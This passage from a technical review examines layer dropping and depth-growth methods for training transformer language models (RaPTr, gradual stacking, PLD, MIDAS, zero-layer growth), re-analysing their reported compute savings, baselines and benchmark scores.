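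BERT-Large also had a lower loss with all its layers than with one missing, although it had never trained with all of them, so restoring a layer improved the model immediately. The theorem limits only the size of the change, and Panigrahi and colleagues say their analysis does not explain why the loss falls. One possible reason is that the full model acts roughly like an average of its subnetworks, and the loss from averaging the scores behind several predictions is never higher than the average of their separate losses.

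A smooth transition is weak evidence of a better final model. Karp and colleagues had tested growth operators and found that a low loss at the moment of growth was a poor predictor of the final loss.

### Skipping layers on many GPUs

On one GPU, a program can skip a layer with an if-statement. With several GPUs, each processes part of the batch, and they then average their gradients. Standard PyTorch code requires every GPU to supply a gradient for every weight, so training stops with an error if a GPU skips a layer. Panigrahi and colleagues had a similar problem in JAX, another machine-learning library.

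Their solution relies on all layers having the same structure. To run k of the L layers, the program builds a network with k positions and fills each position with a weighted sum of all the layers' weights:

weights at position i = c_{i1}θ₁ + c_{i2}θ₂ + … + c_{iL}θ_L

θ_j is the weights of layer j. In each sum, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. Running layers 1 and 3 of a 3-layer model uses the coefficients (1, 0, 0) for the first position and (0, 0, 1) for the second. Layer 2 doesn't affect the output but is still part of the calculation, so its gradient is zero rather than missing. This construction requires the same k on every GPU, so the number of layers run has to be fixed within a stage or at least agreed for each step.

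The sums add a little arithmetic. For simple linear layers and B tokens per GPU, Panigrahi and colleagues estimate the relative cost as

1 + 2L/(2B + 1)

With 24 layers and 1,024 tokens, the overhead is 2.3%. Their formula leaves out one of the two matrix products in the backward pass, and including it lowers the overhead to 1.6%. The overhead grows when each GPU has fewer tokens, because the sums take the same amount of work at any batch size. For very deep models, they suggest dividing the layers into groups and choosing some layers from each. With 100 layers in ten groups, this cuts the extra additions tenfold.

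Based on training speeds measured at each depth, using 1.33 times fewer FLOPs made BERT-Base training 1.26 times faster, and using 1.2 times fewer made UL2 training 1.19 times faster. The measurements come from Google's TPU chips, so the speedups could differ on other hardware. Unlike stacking, training random subnetworks doesn't reduce communication between chips if they still exchange gradients for every layer.

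Elhoushi and colleagues let each sequence in a batch skip its own set of layers, so a layer processes only the sequences that kept it. This saves as many FLOPs as skipping layers for the whole batch, and it gave a lower loss at every dropping rate they compared. It should also balance the work across GPUs if each GPU has many sequences. But the hardware still loads nearly every layer's weights on each step, so the time saved depends on whether batches are large enough that arithmetic takes most of the time. The paper reports training savings in FLOPs but gives no measured training times.

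### Layer dropping since RaPTr

Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 experiments, on models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. Their preferred schedule resembles RaPTr in reducing dropping steadily to zero during training, and PLD in dropping the top layers most often. At a constant 20% saving on the 906-million-parameter model, the loss was 1.998 when dropping increased with depth, 2.004 when it affected every other layer and 2.008 when it was the same for all layers. Elhoushi and colleagues did not test RaPTr's arrangement, which never skips the top layer, so the two studies do not settle which layers should run most often.

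Their schedule also limits how much compute can be saved. If the top layer starts with a dropping rate of r, the average rate is r/2 over depth and r/4 over both depth and time. Even with r close to 1, the schedule saves only about 25%. Their largest model used r = 0.99 and saved that much, finishing with a loss of 1.663. They did not train an ordinary model of that size for comparison, so how much the saving reduced quality is unknown.

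Most of the runs used 20 training tokens per parameter. In longer runs of the smaller models, the loss typically stayed within about 0.5% of the baseline's. At a loss of 2, that is a difference of 0.01, as large as several of the differences between methods. Shortening an ordinary run might raise the loss by no more than that.

Training with layer dropping can also speed up text generation. With every other layer removed, the 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with dropping had a loss of 2.13, compared with 6.45 for the one trained normally. A shortened copy of the model can therefore draft several tokens for the full model to check at once, a technique called speculative decoding. This made generation 1.54 times faster for the model trained with dropping and 1.02 times faster for the other. Anyone who needs that speed might accept a small loss in quality even if dropping saved no training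 compute.

Letting a model learn which layers to skip has been less successful. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) added trainable gates that could bypass the middle of a 12-layer model. Even assuming each closed gate saved as much compute as possible, the gated models did no better than ordinary models with fewer layers.

Singh, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism*, left out layers on each GPU to save memory. Each GPU trains its own fixed subset of the layers, so it doesn't need to store the rest. GPUs that share layers average those layers' gradients. The researchers compared runs at equal FLOPs, so a run in which each GPU had half the layers took twice as many steps.

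In the best runs, peak memory fell by 40% for a 500-million-parameter model and by 28% for a one-billion-parameter model, and validation loss was equal to or lower than with ordinary training. These subsets never grew, so a final full-depth stage may not always be necessary when the model trains for more steps. The savings were mainly in memory, not compute.

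## 2024: results of dropping and stacking at matched compute

Panigrahi and colleagues compared RaPTr with gradual stacking, progressive layer dropping (PLD) and ordinary training on two sizes of BERT and on a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. On short BERT runs, RaPTr and stacking both beat a baseline with the same compute. On the longest runs, the losses of RaPTr, stacking and the baseline finished within 0.02 of each other once each method had a good schedule. PLD had the highest loss wherever they tested it, but they left it out of the BERT comparison with tuned learning rates.

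### BERT-Base at equal steps

In the first test, Panigrahi and colleagues trained BERT-Base with each method for 675,000 steps, using a peak learning rate of 0.0001 that they did not tune. Stacking, RaPTr and PLD each ran about 9 layers per step on average, so all three used the same FLOPs. The baseline used 1.33 times as many. The last column averages the scores on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2 after fine-tuning.

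| Method | Stage schedule | Relative FLOPs | Validation loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1.33 | 1.76 | 87.8 |
| PLD | – | 1 | 1.80 | 87.2 |
| Stacking | 6-8-10-12 | 1 | 1.78 | – |
| Stacking | 6-9-12 | 1 | 1.77 | 87.3 |
| RaPTr | 6-8-10-12 | 1 | 1.75 | 88.1 |
| RaPTr | 6-9-12 | 1 | 1.75 | 87.5 |

The clearest result is RaPTr's lead of 0.05 over PLD. Both methods skip random layers and save the same compute, so the gap supports skipping early in training rather than late. However, both were trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, which may not suit both. Zhang and He found that PLD gained little at that rate and did much better at 0.001. Their batches were 16 times as large, which usually allows a higher rate, so 0.0001 is not necessarily too low here. But without results at a second rate, the size of PLD's deficit is uncertain.

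RaPTr's loss is only 0.01 lower than the baseline's. Two other RaPTr schedules, 3-6-9-12 and 4-8-12, whose stage lengths Panigrahi and colleagues adjusted so that they also averaged 9 layers, matched the baseline's loss of 1.76. The fine-tuning scores are no more decisive. The two RaPTr schedules in the table have the same loss, but their fine-tuning scores differ by 0.6 points, twice the gap between the baseline and the better of the two.

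Stacking did surprisingly badly in the 2024 test, finishing 0.01 to 0.02 above the baseline at an average depth of 9 layers. Reddi, Miryoosefi and colleagues had used the same number of steps, peak rate and average depth, but their gradual stacking run with proportional stages finished 0.068 below their baseline.

The 2023 run started with 3 layers and trained the full model for 40% of its steps, while the 2024 runs started with 6 layers and trained the full model for a quarter or a third of theirs. Time at full depth can't fully explain the difference in results, because another 2023 run trained the full model for only a quarter of its steps and still beat its baseline by 0.050. Panigrahi and colleagues tried a 3-6-9-12 schedule for RaPTr but report no stacking run with it, so this table may understate what stacking can do.

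### Equal FLOPs and tuned learning rates

For the second test, Panigrahi and colleagues shortened the baseline's training so that it used the same FLOPs as the other methods. They also tuned the peak learning rate for every method, trying four values between 0.0001 and 0.0004 on BERT-Base. For BERT-Large, the final version of the paper lists only 0.0001 and 0.00016, while the first version, from February 2024, also lists 0.00025.

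The budgets below are in steps of ordinary training. On BERT-Base, 510,000 ordinary steps use as much compute as 680,000 steps at an average of 9 layers. On BERT-Large, both staged methods used the schedule 6-12-18-24, which averages 15 layers when the stages are equally long, so 625,000 ordinary steps use as much compute as a million staged steps.

| Model | Budget | Baseline loss | Stacking loss | RaPTr loss | Saving from stacking | Saving from RaPTr |
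|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 75,000 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 26% | 29% |
| BERT-Base | 170,000 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.86 | 13% | 24% |
| BERT-Base | 510,000 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.73 | −7% | 7% |
| BERT-Large | 62,500 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 21% | 14% |
| BERT-Large | 140,000 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 18% | 12% |
| BERT-Large | 625,000 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −7% | −7% |

The savings in the last two columns are estimates, calculated using Wen and colleagues' method for comparing optimisers. They measure how much less compute each method used than the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A negative number means the method used more. The calculation assumes that the baseline's loss falls linearly with the logarithm of its steps between measured runs. The real curve probably flattens as steps increase, which would make the savings at the shorter budgets slightly smaller.

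The savings shrink at longer budgets, as they did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments. At the longest budgets they are too small to measure reliably, because the published losses have only two decimal places. A difference of 0.01 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02, and a saving of 7% could be anything from zero to about 14%.

Tuning the learning rate mattered more than the choice of method. The tuned baseline reached a loss of 1.74 in 510,000 steps, while the untuned baseline in the first test reached only 1.76 in 675,000. The tuned baseline also beat the 1.75 that untuned RaPTr reached with the same compute. If the trend in the tuned losses continued, a tuned baseline would reach about 1.70 in 675,000 steps, below RaPTr's tuned loss of 1.73. So the claim that RaPTr matches ordinary training on BERT-Base with 1.33 times fewer FLOPs depends on an untuned baseline.

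The first of two remaining differences that affect the baseline is the learning rate schedule. As in Reddi and colleagues' experiments, the staged runs held the rate at its peak until the final stage, which mainly helped on BERT, according to the first version of the paper. Panigrahi and colleagues report no BERT baseline that held its peak rate for as long, although a higher peak could make up for some of the difference.

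The second is time, because staging reduced training time slightly less than it reduced compute on the hardware used. Matching the methods by time would therefore give the baseline about 5% more steps. Going by the trend in the table, those steps would lower its loss by about 0.007, which is most of RaPTr's lead at the longest budget.

The better method also differed between the two model sizes. On BERT-Base, RaPTr was ahead of stacking at every budget. On BERT-Large, stacking was ahead at the two shorter budgets and level at the longest. RaPTr's schedule may have held it back on BERT-Large. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend starting with half the layers, but their BERT-Large run started with an average of 6 out of 24. The first and last layers always ran, which left an average of 4 from the other 22, so each of those ran on only 18% of the steps in that stage.

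This test did not include PLD, so the paper has no BERT comparison between PLD and a baseline at equal FLOPs. The first test allows a rough estimate. PLD reached a loss of 1.80 there with the compute of about 506,000 ordinary steps. Based on the trend in the table, a tuned baseline would reach that loss in about 340,000 steps, or two thirds of the compute. PLD's learning rate was untuned, but tuning lowered the losses of stacking and RaPTr by only 0.02 each, and PLD's loss would need to fall by 0.06 to match the baseline.

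### The depth rules of bert2BERT, MSG and LEMON

Panigrahi and colleagues also compared the rules that bert2BERT, MSG and LEMON use to add layers. They grew BERT-Base over 300,000 steps from random weights and kept its width constant. All the runs used RaPTr's learning rate schedule. The scores are averages over eight fine-tuning tasks.

| Rule for new layers | Stage schedule | Validation loss | Average score |
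|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT: copy the whole stack on top | 3-6-12 | 1.85 | 79.5 |
| MSG: copy the top layers and phase them in | 3-6-12 | 1.87 | 79.1 |
| MSG: copy the top layers and phase them in | 6-9-12 | 1.84 | 80.6 |
| Gradual stacking: copy the top layers | 6-9-12 | 1.84 | 79.7 |
| LEMON: put each copy beside its source | 6-9-12 | 1.83 | 80.8 |
| MSG's phasing in with LEMON's placement | 6-9-12 | 1.84 | 80.4 |
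| RaPTr (no copying) | 6-9-12 | 1.83 | 81.0 |

(The paper gives LEMON's average as 81.1, which would put it ahead of RaPTr, but the eight scores it lists average 80.8.)

The two runs with the 3-6-12 schedule probably used less compute than the others. The paper divides training into equal stages unless it states otherwise, and it gives no other stage lengths for this test. With equal stages, 3-6-12 averages 7 layers and 6-9-12 averages 9, so the 3-6-12 runs would have used 22% less compute. The trend in the tuned baselines suggests that a cut of that size would raise the loss by almost 0.04. The loss of the 3-6-12 runs was only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of the others, so the difference in compute could explain the whole gap.

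Another experiment in the paper gives similar evidence. In it, the feed-forward sub-layers grew from 768 units to 1,536 and then 3,072, the same proportions as 3-6-12. The reported 1.7-fold reduction in FLOPs matches stages of equal length. However, the paper also gives an average of 2,048 units, which would mean a reduction of only 1.5-fold, so the evidence is not conclusive. Doubling the stack was slightly worse than adding three layers at a time if the 3-6-12 runs averaged 9 layers, but the table shows no disadvantage from doubling if they averaged 7.

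The four copying runs with the schedule 6-9-12 make a cleaner comparison. They placed the copies either on top or beside their sources, and either phased them in or did not. Neither choice made a consistent difference. With the copies on top, the loss was 1.84 whether or not they were phased in. With each copy beside its source, the loss was 1.83 without phasing in and 1.84 with it. Phasing in raised the fine-tuning average by 0.9 points when the copies were on top but lowered it by 0.4 when they were beside their sources.

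Each switch in the 3-6-12 schedule doubles the depth, so copying the top layers is the same as copying the whole stack. The two runs therefore appear to differ only in whether the new layers were phased in, and the run that phased them in did slightly worse. In MSG's original experiments, by contrast, masks raised the average GLUE score by about a point. Those experiments also grew the model's width, which may benefit more than depth from a gradual start.

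RaPTr tied with LEMON's rule for the lowest loss. Its fine-tuning average was 1.3 points higher than stacking's, but almost half of that gap came from MRPC, a small task on whether two sentences mean the same thing. RaPTr also led by 1.6 points on MNLI. This is stronger evidence because MNLI is large and scores varied by only a few tenths of a point across repeats.

Some of the other scores differ between versions of the paper, although the pretraining losses are the same. Stacking's score on SST-2 fell from 90.0 in the October 2024 version to 89.0 in the final version, and the QNLI score of MSG with the schedule 3-6-12 fell from 85.1 to 83.9. Both changes are larger than the standard deviations in either version, so a one-point lead on a single task could disappear if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

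The test does not rank the full methods, because it leaves out bert2BERT's rule for borrowing heads and feed-forward units from the next layer, and the learning rate schedules that LEMON and MSG used for their grown models. Panigrahi and colleagues describe LEMON's rule only as placing each copied layer next to its source, and don't mention starting the new layers as the identity, the feature that makes LEMON lossless. The results suggest that the placement of copied layers makes little difference to a BERT-Base grown from scratch, but they don't show how well LEMON works when it starts from a trained model.

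### Skipping heads and feed-forward units

Panigrahi and colleagues also compared the versions of RaPTr that skip attention heads or feed-forward units with MSG's growth rules, over 300,000 steps.

| Part that grows | MSG loss | RaPTr loss | MSG score | RaPTr score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, 6-9-12 | 2.07 | 1.84 | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| Feed-forward units, 768-1536-3072 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

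The large gap for attention heads is weak evidence about the two methods, because MSG's result is implausibly poor. The trend in the tuned baselines suggests that an ordinary BERT-Base would reach a loss of 2.07 in little more than 80,000 steps. In Yao and colleagues' BERT-Large run, MSG grew the number of heads and still beat its baseline on GLUE. The head-growing rule may have failed in this set-up for some other reason, such as the learning rate schedule.

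Skipping heads also saves little compute. The attention sub-layer holds a third of a layer's weights, so running 9 of 12 heads on average saves about 8% of the layer's FLOPs. Growing the feed-forward units in equal stages saves about 28%, slightly more than skipping a quarter of the layers. The final loss was 1.84, compared with 1.83 when RaPTr skipped whole layers. Skipping parts of every layer may therefore work about as well as skipping whole layers, but the paper gives no measured training times for these variants.

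### UL2 with 1.6 billion parameters

The larger tests used UL2, a Google method for training language models to fill in different kinds of missing text. The model had 24 layers and trained for 400,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Panigrahi and colleagues tried four peak learning rates and chose 0.01. RaPTr, stacking and PLD ran an average of 20 layers per step, which saves 17% of the compute.

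The models were tested without fine-tuning, with one worked example before each question. The average score covers three question-answering tests and SuperGLUE. The table combines results from the main text, the appendix and the first version of the paper.

| Method | Stage schedule | Relative FLOPs | Validation loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1.2 | 2.06 | 40.4 |
| Baseline, shortened | – | 1 | 2.07 | 40.7 |
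| PLD | – | 1 | 2.09 | 38.5 |
| Stacking | 12-16-20-24 | 1 | 2.08 | 36.3 |
| Stacking | 6-12-18-24 | 1 | 2.06 | 38.8 |
| RaPTr | 12-16-20-24 | 1 | 2.08 | 40.3 |
| RaPTr, full depth first | 12-16-20-24 | 1 | 2.06 | 41.9 |
| RaPTr, full depth first | 6-12-18-24 | 1 | 2.06 | 41.2 |
| RaPTr, rate falling from the start | 12-16-20-24 | 1 | 2.07 | 40.8 |

"Full depth first" marks the runs that began with 30,000 full-depth steps. Panigrahi and colleagues shortened the final stage by the same number of steps to keep the compute equal.

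The main text of the final paper includes only four of these runs: the longer baseline, PLD, stacking at 2.08 and RaPTr at 2.06. In these runs, RaPTr matches ordinary training with less compute and beats stacking by 0.02, but it uses its better recipe while stacking uses its worse schedule. RaPTr and stacking tie at 2.08 on the schedule 12-16-20-24 without the full-depth start, and at 2.06 when each uses its better recipe.

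The two stacking schedules use the same compute, but 12-16-20-24 trains the full model for 160,000 steps, while 6-12-18-24 trains it for about 228,000 because its early stages are much shallower. Switching from the first schedule to the second lowered stacking's loss by 0.02 and raised its average score by 2.5 points. Panigrahi and colleagues tried only these two schedules for stacking on UL2, so a third might do better.

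Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that RaPTr is less sensitive to the schedule, since both of its schedules reached 2.06. That is convenient for anyone who can do only one large run. But both runs included the full-depth start, which is itself a scheduling choice. It lowered RaPTr's loss by 0.02, as much as the change of schedule did for stacking, and they say that their analysis does not explain why it helps.

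At equal FLOPs, RaPTr's loss was 0.01 lower than the baseline's and its average score was 1.2 points higher. The learning rate schedule could account for nearly all of this difference. The baseline's rate fell along a cosine curve, while RaPTr's stayed at its peak until the final stage. When RaPTr's rate also fell from the start, its loss was 2.07 and its score 40.8, almost the same as the shortened baseline's 2.07 and 40.7. That RaPTr run also appears to have included the full-depth start. The paper reports no UL2 baseline that held its rate constant for longer.

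The UL2 results also cast doubt on one explanation for the shrinking savings on BERT, which is that RaPTr and stacking help most when a model sees its data only a few times, as the first version of the paper suggests. The UL2 run used less than one pass through its largest source of text, yet the lead over an equal-FLOP baseline was only 0.01. Run length may matter more than repetition. UL2 trained on about 65 tokens per parameter, which gave the full-depth baseline plenty of time to learn.

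### Better answers at the same loss

Panigrahi and colleagues also claim that models trained with RaPTr do better on other tasks than expected from their validation loss. Over 12 tasks with one worked example, RaPTr averaged 35.3, the longer baseline 33.8 and stacking 31.1. Over the eight tasks they tested with five examples, the averages were 40.2, 38.8 and 36.0, respectively.

With five examples, about three quarters of RaPTr's lead over the baseline in average score comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. RaPTr scored 38.7 on it and the baseline 30.5. Over the other seven tasks, RaPTr's average lead is less than half a point. With one example, the gains are more evenly spread, and LAMBADA contributes a little over a quarter.

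In the first version of the paper, RaPTr without the full-depth start averaged 34.1 with one example and 37.7 with five, slightly ahead of the longer baseline on one set of tests and behind it on the other. If random skipping were enough to produce better models, this version should have shown a clearer gain, although its higher validation loss would have reduced any gain.

The case for RaPTr over stacking is stronger. When both used the schedule 6-12-18-24, their losses were equal, but RaPTr's average over four tests was 2.4 points higher. Most of the difference came from the three question-answering tests, and SuperGLUE differed by only 0.6 points. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that stacking's shallow early models, which have fewer parameters, may be worse at storing facts. But RaPTr scored higher even on tests that supply the passage containing the answer, so memory for facts can't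 be the only reason. RaPTr's run also started at full depth, unlike stacking's.

RaPTr's reported scores also varied less between runs than the baseline's. On Tydi QA, a question-answering test in several languages, the standard deviation was 1.0 with RaPTr and 3.1 with the baseline. Each figure comes from three runs, which is too few to measure a spread reliably. On LAMBADA with one example, though, RaPTr's scores varied slightly more.

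### The authors' stake in the result

Panigrahi and colleagues tuned their own method, RaPTr, more than the methods they compared it with. On BERT-Base, they tried four stage schedules and eight sets of fixed layers for RaPTr, but reported only two schedules for ordinary gradual stacking. On UL2, they found that starting at full depth helped RaPTr and used that start in the main comparison, but reported stacking's better schedule only in the appendix.

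However, four of the paper's seven authors had also worked on the 2023 paper that introduced gradual stacking, so they had experience with stacking and some interest in its success. That makes a careless implementation less likely, but the difference from their earlier BERT-Base results harder to explain.

Across its versions, the RaPTr paper includes most of the evidence needed to question its headline claims. In the tuned BERT comparison, stacking is ahead of RaPTr on BERT-Large, and the baseline is ahead of both at the longest budget. The first version has this comparison in the main text, while the final version has it in the appendix. The equal-FLOP baseline for UL2 was in the first version's appendix, was missing from the October version, and returned in the final one.

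The claimed savings also changed between versions. The first version's abstract claims "20-33% fewer FLOPs" than standard training, but the underlying ratios of 1.2 and 1.33 correspond to savings of 17% and 25%. The final version's conclusion gives the ratios instead, though they still come from comparing RaPTr with baselines trained for the same number of steps.

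## 2024 to 2026: depth growth on larger and different models

Since 2024, researchers have tested growth mainly on generative language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and one company has used it to train a model with 209 billion. Reported compute savings range from 14% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of baseline, and few studies include one with the same compute and a fully decayed learning rate.

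### One copying step instead of several

*Stacking Your Transformers* describes a method that grows the model only once. The method trains a shallow model briefly, stacks several copies of it to reach full depth, and trains the deeper model for the rest of the run.

The researchers chose this method after comparing four ways to set the new weights, each of which could add layers or width. A model with 400 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, then grew to 1.1 billion parameters and trained on another 97.5 billion tokens. The table shows how much more compute ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. A negative number means ordinary training needed less.

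| How the new weights start | Adding layers | Adding width |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from existing weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned combination of existing weights, as in LiGO | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Set so that the new parts output zero | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random, phased in with a mask | −25.7% | −13.8% |

These figures compare the compute needed to reach the same loss, and a 49% speedup means 33% less compute. They include the compute used to train the small model. Training it on 10 billion tokens took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion, so the comparison with a baseline trained on 100 billion tokens was also close to equal-FLOP. In that comparison, the stacked model had a loss of 2.151 and the baseline 2.204. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences between the three best ways to add layers mean little. Random layers may have done badly because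 this test grew the model in one large step, whereas MSG, the method that introduced the masks, uses many small steps.

The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. With stacking, it matched the loss of a baseline trained on 300 billion tokens while using as much compute as the baseline needed for 194 billion, a saving of 35%. Most of the saving came from training on about 98 billion fewer tokens. Training the small model on the first 10 billion tokens saved only as much compute as the full-size model uses on 7.5 billion. If the result is right, the main benefit of stacking is that the deep model learns faster afterwards.

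Neither model's learning rate had fully decayed, because the researchers planned much longer runs and stopped them early to free the computers for other jobs. A full decay would have improved both models, so the measured speedup could be too high or too low. Late in a run, the loss falls so slowly that a small change in the gap between the two models would greatly change the speedup.

The paper also lists only one peak learning rate for each model size. If that rate was too low for ordinary training, stacking could look better than it is. The 1.1-billion-parameter baseline was at least typical of its time. It averaged 50.1 on seven tests, while Pythia-1B, a public model trained on about as many tokens, averaged 50.5.

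The advantage shrank in a longer run of a model with 410 million parameters, from a saving of 35% at 400 billion tokens to 24% at 700 billion. Savings had also shrunk with longer training in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, but this run was extreme, reaching about 1,700 tokens per parameter. The researchers extrapolate the gap in loss and expect it to remain useful beyond 8 trillion tokens.

### When to copy, and how many times

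To find the best time to grow, the researchers trained small models on 0 to 50 billion tokens, stacked four copies of each, and compared the results at equal FLOPs. Stacking untrained copies worked about as well as ordinary training, so repeating the same weights is not useful in itself. A single billion tokens of training before stacking was enough for a clear speedup. They fitted the best number of tokens for the small model, d, with the formula

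log₁₀ d = 0.88 log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

where N is the number of parameters in the final model and C is the total compute in FLOPs. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, C is about 8.4 × 10²² and d is about 11 billion. The small model would then use only 0.14% of the compute. The formula also makes longer runs grow earlier, with d falling to 6.6 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both examples go far beyond the data, which came from models of up to 3 billion parameters.

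The best growth factor was between 2 and 4, and the paper recommends 4. Starting from two layers still helped a 32-layer model, but starting from one was worse than ordinary training.

Copying layers once also worked better than copying them twice. For a 24-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two-step version trained 6 layers on 10 billion tokens, doubled to 12 layers for another 10 billion, and then doubled to 24. After 100 billion tokens, the one-step model's average accuracy was 2.4 points higher. The two-step version had used slightly more compute before reaching full depth, so a smaller budget does not explain its lower score. The paper calls the two-step method gradual stacking, but it is the doubling method from 2019. The experiment did not test the method of Reddi and colleagues, who added a few layers per stage.

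The choice of layers to copy mattered too. In a test that grew 6 layers to 24, repeating the whole stack was among the best options, while repeating only the bottom three layers was worse than ordinary training. Placing each copy beside its source worked well at first but then fell behind. In GPT-2, however, Bu found almost no difference between this arrangement and repeating the whole stack, and Panigrahi and colleagues found the same in BERT.

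### Copying the middle, and better reasoning

Growth may also change what a model is good at. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) introduced MIDAS, a version of gradual stacking that copies the middle block of layers instead of the top one. They argue that the top layers have a special role, and that copying them into the middle of a deeper model disrupts that role.

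They trained models on about 500 billion tokens with the same mixture of tasks as Panigrahi and colleagues' UL2 models. Stage i took a share of the training steps proportional to i², or to i³ in the run marked "longer late stages". The relative compute figures in the table are estimates based on the number of layers. Closed-book questions require the model to remember the answer, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains it.

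| Model | Method | Relative compute | Loss | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Baseline | 100% | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1B | Gradual stacking | 81% | 2.024 | 11.0 | 31.6 | 17.3 |
| 1B | MIDAS | 81% | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 1B | MIDAS, longer late stages | 86% | 1.999 | 12.5 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| 2B | Baseline | 100% | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
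| 2B | Gradual stacking | 81% | 1.945 | 14.2 | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| 2B | MIDAS | 81% | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8B | Baseline | 100% | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8B | MIDAS | 79% | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The models in this comparison trained for the same number of steps. The researchers tuned the peak learning rate for the baseline and lowered every model's rate along a full cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, but they did not train a shorter baseline with MIDAS's compute. Panigrahi and colleagues' similar model had worsened by only about 0.01 when they cut its steps by a sixth. By that measure, the 1B MIDAS model, which trails by 0.013, is no better than a shorter ordinary run. The larger models trail by only 0.003, so they may have a slight advantage.

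The maths results are more impressive because MIDAS beat a baseline that used more compute. Training the baseline for less time to match MIDAS's compute would be unlikely to close the gap. All five 1B MIDAS runs beat the baseline on word problems, scoring 27.0 to 33.3. Neither gradual stacking run did, so growth alone does not produce the gain.

These scores come from tests in which an external calculator did the arithmetic. Without the calculator, the 2B model still led after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, solving 10.4% compared with 5.3% for the baseline. The 8B model solved 15.2%, compared with 12.3% for its baseline.

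Saunshi and colleagues also wrote simple artificial tasks to isolate the skills involved. In one, the model reads a short program that assigns values to several variables, then reports the value of one of them. MIDAS was right 86% of the time and the baseline 50%, against 20% for guessing. When the model had to trace the value through a second variable, neither model scored far above chance. Fine-tuning on 64 examples of this harder version raised MIDAS to 69% and the baseline to 44%.

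The researchers explain this by the resemblance of stacked models to looped models, which run the same layers several times and may therefore suit problems solved in repeated steps. The weights of copied blocks stayed similar through the end of training. In a looped model, the middle layers also behaved most alike, even though every layer had the same weights. The researchers present the link to reasoning as a conjecture.

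### What the upper layers do

In an ordinary pre-LN model, the upper half of the layers often contributes little to the prediction. Kapl and colleagues tested whether growth changes this. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, using the ordinary method, MIDAS and their own variant, LIDAS. When the number of blocks is even, no block lies in the middle, so LIDAS copies the layers around the midpoint even if they belong to two different blocks.

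They also tested LN-Scaling, a change to the normalisation meant to make the upper layers more useful without growing the model. The table shows the results for the larger model, including scores after further training on mathematical text. Saunshi and colleagues designed the "artificial tasks" in the table.

| Method | Loss | Maths word problems | Artificial tasks | Word problems after maths text | Artificial tasks after maths text |
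|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 | 17.8 | 50.6 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 55.5 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 | 24.6 | 53.0 |

The comparison is again at equal steps, and the grown models trained 29% faster. It confirms that growing from the middle raises loss little, if at all, and it supports a gain in reasoning. But training on mathematical text almost removed the larger model's advantage on word problems, so better data might provide most of the benefit. The advantage on the artificial tasks remained large.

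To examine the upper layers, the researchers trained a small adapter for each layer that turned its output into a prediction, as if the model ended there. On a variable-tracking task, the baseline nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. They seem to use their depth more fully, which may make them harder to shorten after training.

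Greater use of the upper layers does not fully explain the better reasoning. By the same measures, LN-Scaling used them less than the baseline did, yet scored almost 10 points higher on the artificial tasks. Its lower score on word problems suggests that the artificial tasks are an imperfect guide to mathematical ability.

### Starting with no layers at all

Bu reports the largest saving, about 80%, from models that start with one transformer layer or none. A zero-layer model looks up a vector for each token and predicts the next token directly from it. After most of the run, Bu adds all the missing layers at once with random weights. In the largest test, such a model grew to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters.

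The learning rate schedule makes such late growth possible. The rate rises over the first 2% of the steps, stays constant for 88% and falls to zero over the last 10%. In a run of 600,000 steps, the model grew at step 480,000. Its loss jumped, but about 40,000 steps later it was close to that of a full-depth model at the same step. Bu calls this interval the mixing time.

While the learning rate is constant, the mixing time hardly depends on when the model grows. Bu could therefore measure it with two short runs, one at full depth from the start and one that grew just after warm-up, and stop both when their losses met. The model then needs to grow at least that long before the learning rate's final decay. The mixing time depends on the amount of data rather than the number of updates. In one test, quadrupling the batch size after growth gave a similar final loss with far fewer steps.

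At equal steps, the 7-billion-parameter model finished within 0.2% of the baseline's loss and a 124-million-parameter model within 0.5%. Bu estimates compute as proportional to the number of parameters, which gives

(0.8 × small model + 0.2 × large model) / large model

The large test used 22% of the baseline's compute, because its zero-layer model had 0.15 billion parameters. The small test used 45%, because its zero-layer model had 39 million of the full model's 124 million parameters, mostly in the matrix used to predict the next token. The saving is therefore closer to 55% than 80% for a small model with a large vocabulary.

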